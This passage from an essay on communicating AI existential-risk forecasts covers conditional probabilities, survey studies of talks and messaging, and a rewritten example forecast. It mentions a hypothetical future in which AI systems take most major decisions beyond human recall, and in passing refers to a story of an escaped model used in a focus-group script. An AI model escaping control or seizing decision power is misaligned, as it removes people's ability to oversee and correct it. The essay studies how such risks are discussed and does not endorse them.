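Putting the forecast and the proposal in separate documents, or having different people write them, should at least reduce solution aversion. The proposal may also lose less support than its author fears. Engagious found that participants supported six specific policies, including a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to these policies than to "more regulation" in general. But readers of a forecast published alone don't learn what could be done about the risk. Journalists may also report on the two documents together, and readers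 who discover the proposal later may think the forecaster was hiding it.

### Conditional forecasts

Suppose the researcher says there is a 20% chance that by 2040 AI systems will make most major decisions in government and business, and that people will be unable to take this power back. Her figure includes a guess about what governments will do, which listeners can't see. She might think the chance is 30% without a new law and 10% with one, and that such a law is as likely as not:

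P(loss of control) = (0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 20%

If she gives the two conditional figures, listeners can see that she thinks people can still change the outcome, so they don't have to guess whether she has accepted it as inevitable. They can also disagree with one figure and keep the others. Someone who accepts her conditional figures but thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing would put the overall risk at 14%. No one has tested whether this wording makes people less likely to suspect her motives.

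However, the conditions attached to a figure are easily lost when others repeat it. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction in its modelling. In 2016, a report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group, treated this as an estimate and concluded that a typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a road accident. *The Atlantic* built an article around the comparison, and corrected it after the group admitted its mistake. The corrections showed that the 0.1% figure was not an estimate, but they did not show that extinction was less likely than people had thought.

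A condition can also sound like a proposal. "If governments pass no new law" suggests that they should pass one, even if the researcher is only describing a possibility. She can weaken that suggestion by adding conditions that nobody is campaigning for, such as a long shortage of computer chips.

### What a Harvard lecture can show

The best-known recent test of a talk about AI risk used a conditional question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before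 and after the event, attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power if AI companies went ahead "largely unimpeded".

Among the 89 people the researchers could match across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but 54 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose only from about 51% to 57%. The median could jump this much because participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers used the middle of each. For example, if five people answer 12.5%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 87.5%, and only the middle person moves up one range, to 70%, the median rises by 20 points and the average by four.

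The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about human extinction. Before it began, 93% of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Their estimates therefore can't show what the public thinks, or even what people at Harvard think. A headline about a 70% chance of extinction would also leave out the assumption that companies are unimpeded.

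Without a control group, it is hard to tell why the estimates rose. News is an unlikely cause, because the event lasted only about an hour. Soares's arguments may have persuaded people, or people may have wanted to agree with him or the rest of the audience, or they may have thought harder about the question. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they may have reacted differently.

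In the survey, some people's stated estimates rose during one evening, and the change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. We would expect this if the arguments were new to some people and familiar to others, but newcomers may also be more open to social pressure.

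The organisers could have learned more if they had allocated tickets by lottery and then surveyed both the applicants who got in and those who didn't. That would have measured the event's effect on people interested enough to apply. To find out whether attendees heard Soares as an analyst, the organisers would also have needed to ask them what they thought he wanted and why they thought he was speaking. He would be a difficult case, since he argues openly in his book against building superintelligence.

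### Acknowledging what the audience feels

The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman distinguishes a risk's hazard (how much harm it is likely to do) from its outrage (how much it is likely to upset people). In one of his examples, one danger kills 50 people a year across a country, while another has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people in the next decade. Both kill 50 people a year on average, but people find the second far less acceptable.

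Outrage also depends on whether people chose the risk, whether they control it and whether they trust those who do. AI should therefore cause a lot of outrage even if the chance of catastrophe is small, because a few companies are taking the risk on everyone's behalf. A listener who is angry about this won't feel better on hearing that the chance is only 2%. The researcher could first say that many people resent having no say in the decision, and then give the figure. Saying that they are right to resent it would go beyond neutral analysis.

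Sandman thinks talking about extinction raises further difficulties, including denial and a sense that nothing can be done. Some people also round a very small chance down to zero. He observes that people with mixed feelings tend to focus on whichever side the speaker neglects. By that logic, someone who wants to alarm them should stress how unlikely the catastrophe is, so that they reply that it would still be terrible. A neutral analyst isn't trying to produce a particular level of alarm, so she should describe both how bad the outcome would be and how likely it is.

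Sandman's advice draws mainly on decades of work with other hazards, such as factories and epidemics. In the messenger experiments, expressing sympathy did not raise the messenger's ratings, so acknowledging feelings may make a forecast easier to listen to without making the forecaster more popular. The nearest evidence on AI comes from Engagious, whose August script included an admission that the dangers sounded like science fiction. Participants mentioned films such as *The Terminator* and took the risk more seriously, but the script also included the story of the escaped model, which may have caused the change.

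In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans explanations of AI in either human terms ("how they think") or mechanical ones ("the mechanisms behind them"). The choice made no substantial difference to their opinions. Another 97 people read warnings about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they had become more worried about humans losing control. The analysis of the warnings compared only answers before and after reading, and the questions about safety testing differed between the two.

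AI experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and randomly assigned each person one of four texts. These included a calm excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Field found no significant difference in their effects. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The texts also had different authors and arguments, so even a clear difference could not have been attributed to tone alone.

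Vivid stories seem to increase concern about AI. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading stories about harm from AI, especially stories about identifiable victims rather than statistics. A forecaster may therefore need a vivid example to help readers understand a danger, but the example can make the danger feel more likely without adding evidence that it is. It may also make the forecaster seem more committed, since readers in the essay experiments were surer of a writer's sincerity when they found the essay persuasive.

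### Choosing whatever message works

Some researchers recommend talking about topics other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, showed 1,063 Americans random sets of four messages about AI and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk did worst overall, although they ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

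This is useful to a campaigner who wants signatures on a petition, but it doesn't measure whether people believed the messages or trusted whoever wrote them. If a campaigner mainly fears extinction but talks about jobs because jobs attract more support, an audience that suspects a hidden agenda would be right. Engagious similarly recommends starting with present problems, then moving on to catastrophe and then regulation. Someone worried about both present problems and catastrophe can follow this sequence honestly, but someone who brings up jobs only to gain credibility for a warning about extinction will be harder to believe if the audience finds out.

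### A forecast rewritten

Suppose the researcher works for a firm that audits AI systems, and writes: "AI will soon be making all the decisions that matter, and we won't be able to take them back. Governments must act before it's too late." She gives no probability, and readers can't tell what "act" means or how she would benefit. She could separate the parts like this.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
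| Prediction | "I think there is a 20% chance that by 2040 AI systems will make most major decisions in government and business and people will be unable to take this power back. I'd say 30% if no new law limits AI, and 10% if a law guarantees that people can overrule it." |
| Preference | "I hope this doesn't happen, even if AI makes better decisions than we do." |
| Interest | "My employer audits AI systems and would probably gain customers from such a law." |
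| Proposal, published separately | "I support the law. You could accept my estimates and still oppose it, because it would slow down some useful services." |

The rewritten version is longer and duller, and fewer people will share it. It also can't prevent every misreading. Some people want AI to make these decisions, and a reader who has met many of them may suspect she is one of them, whatever hopes she states. Her colleagues in the industry may still read it as a complaint about their products.

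Disclosing her employer's interest may even make readers more suspicious of her figures. Readers who dislike regulation may doubt the 30% once they find the proposal, even if it is on a separate page. A newspaper may also print "30% chance that AI takes over" without the condition. She has therefore put the overall figure of 20% first, so that a journalist who quotes only her opening sentence will still report her forecast correctly.
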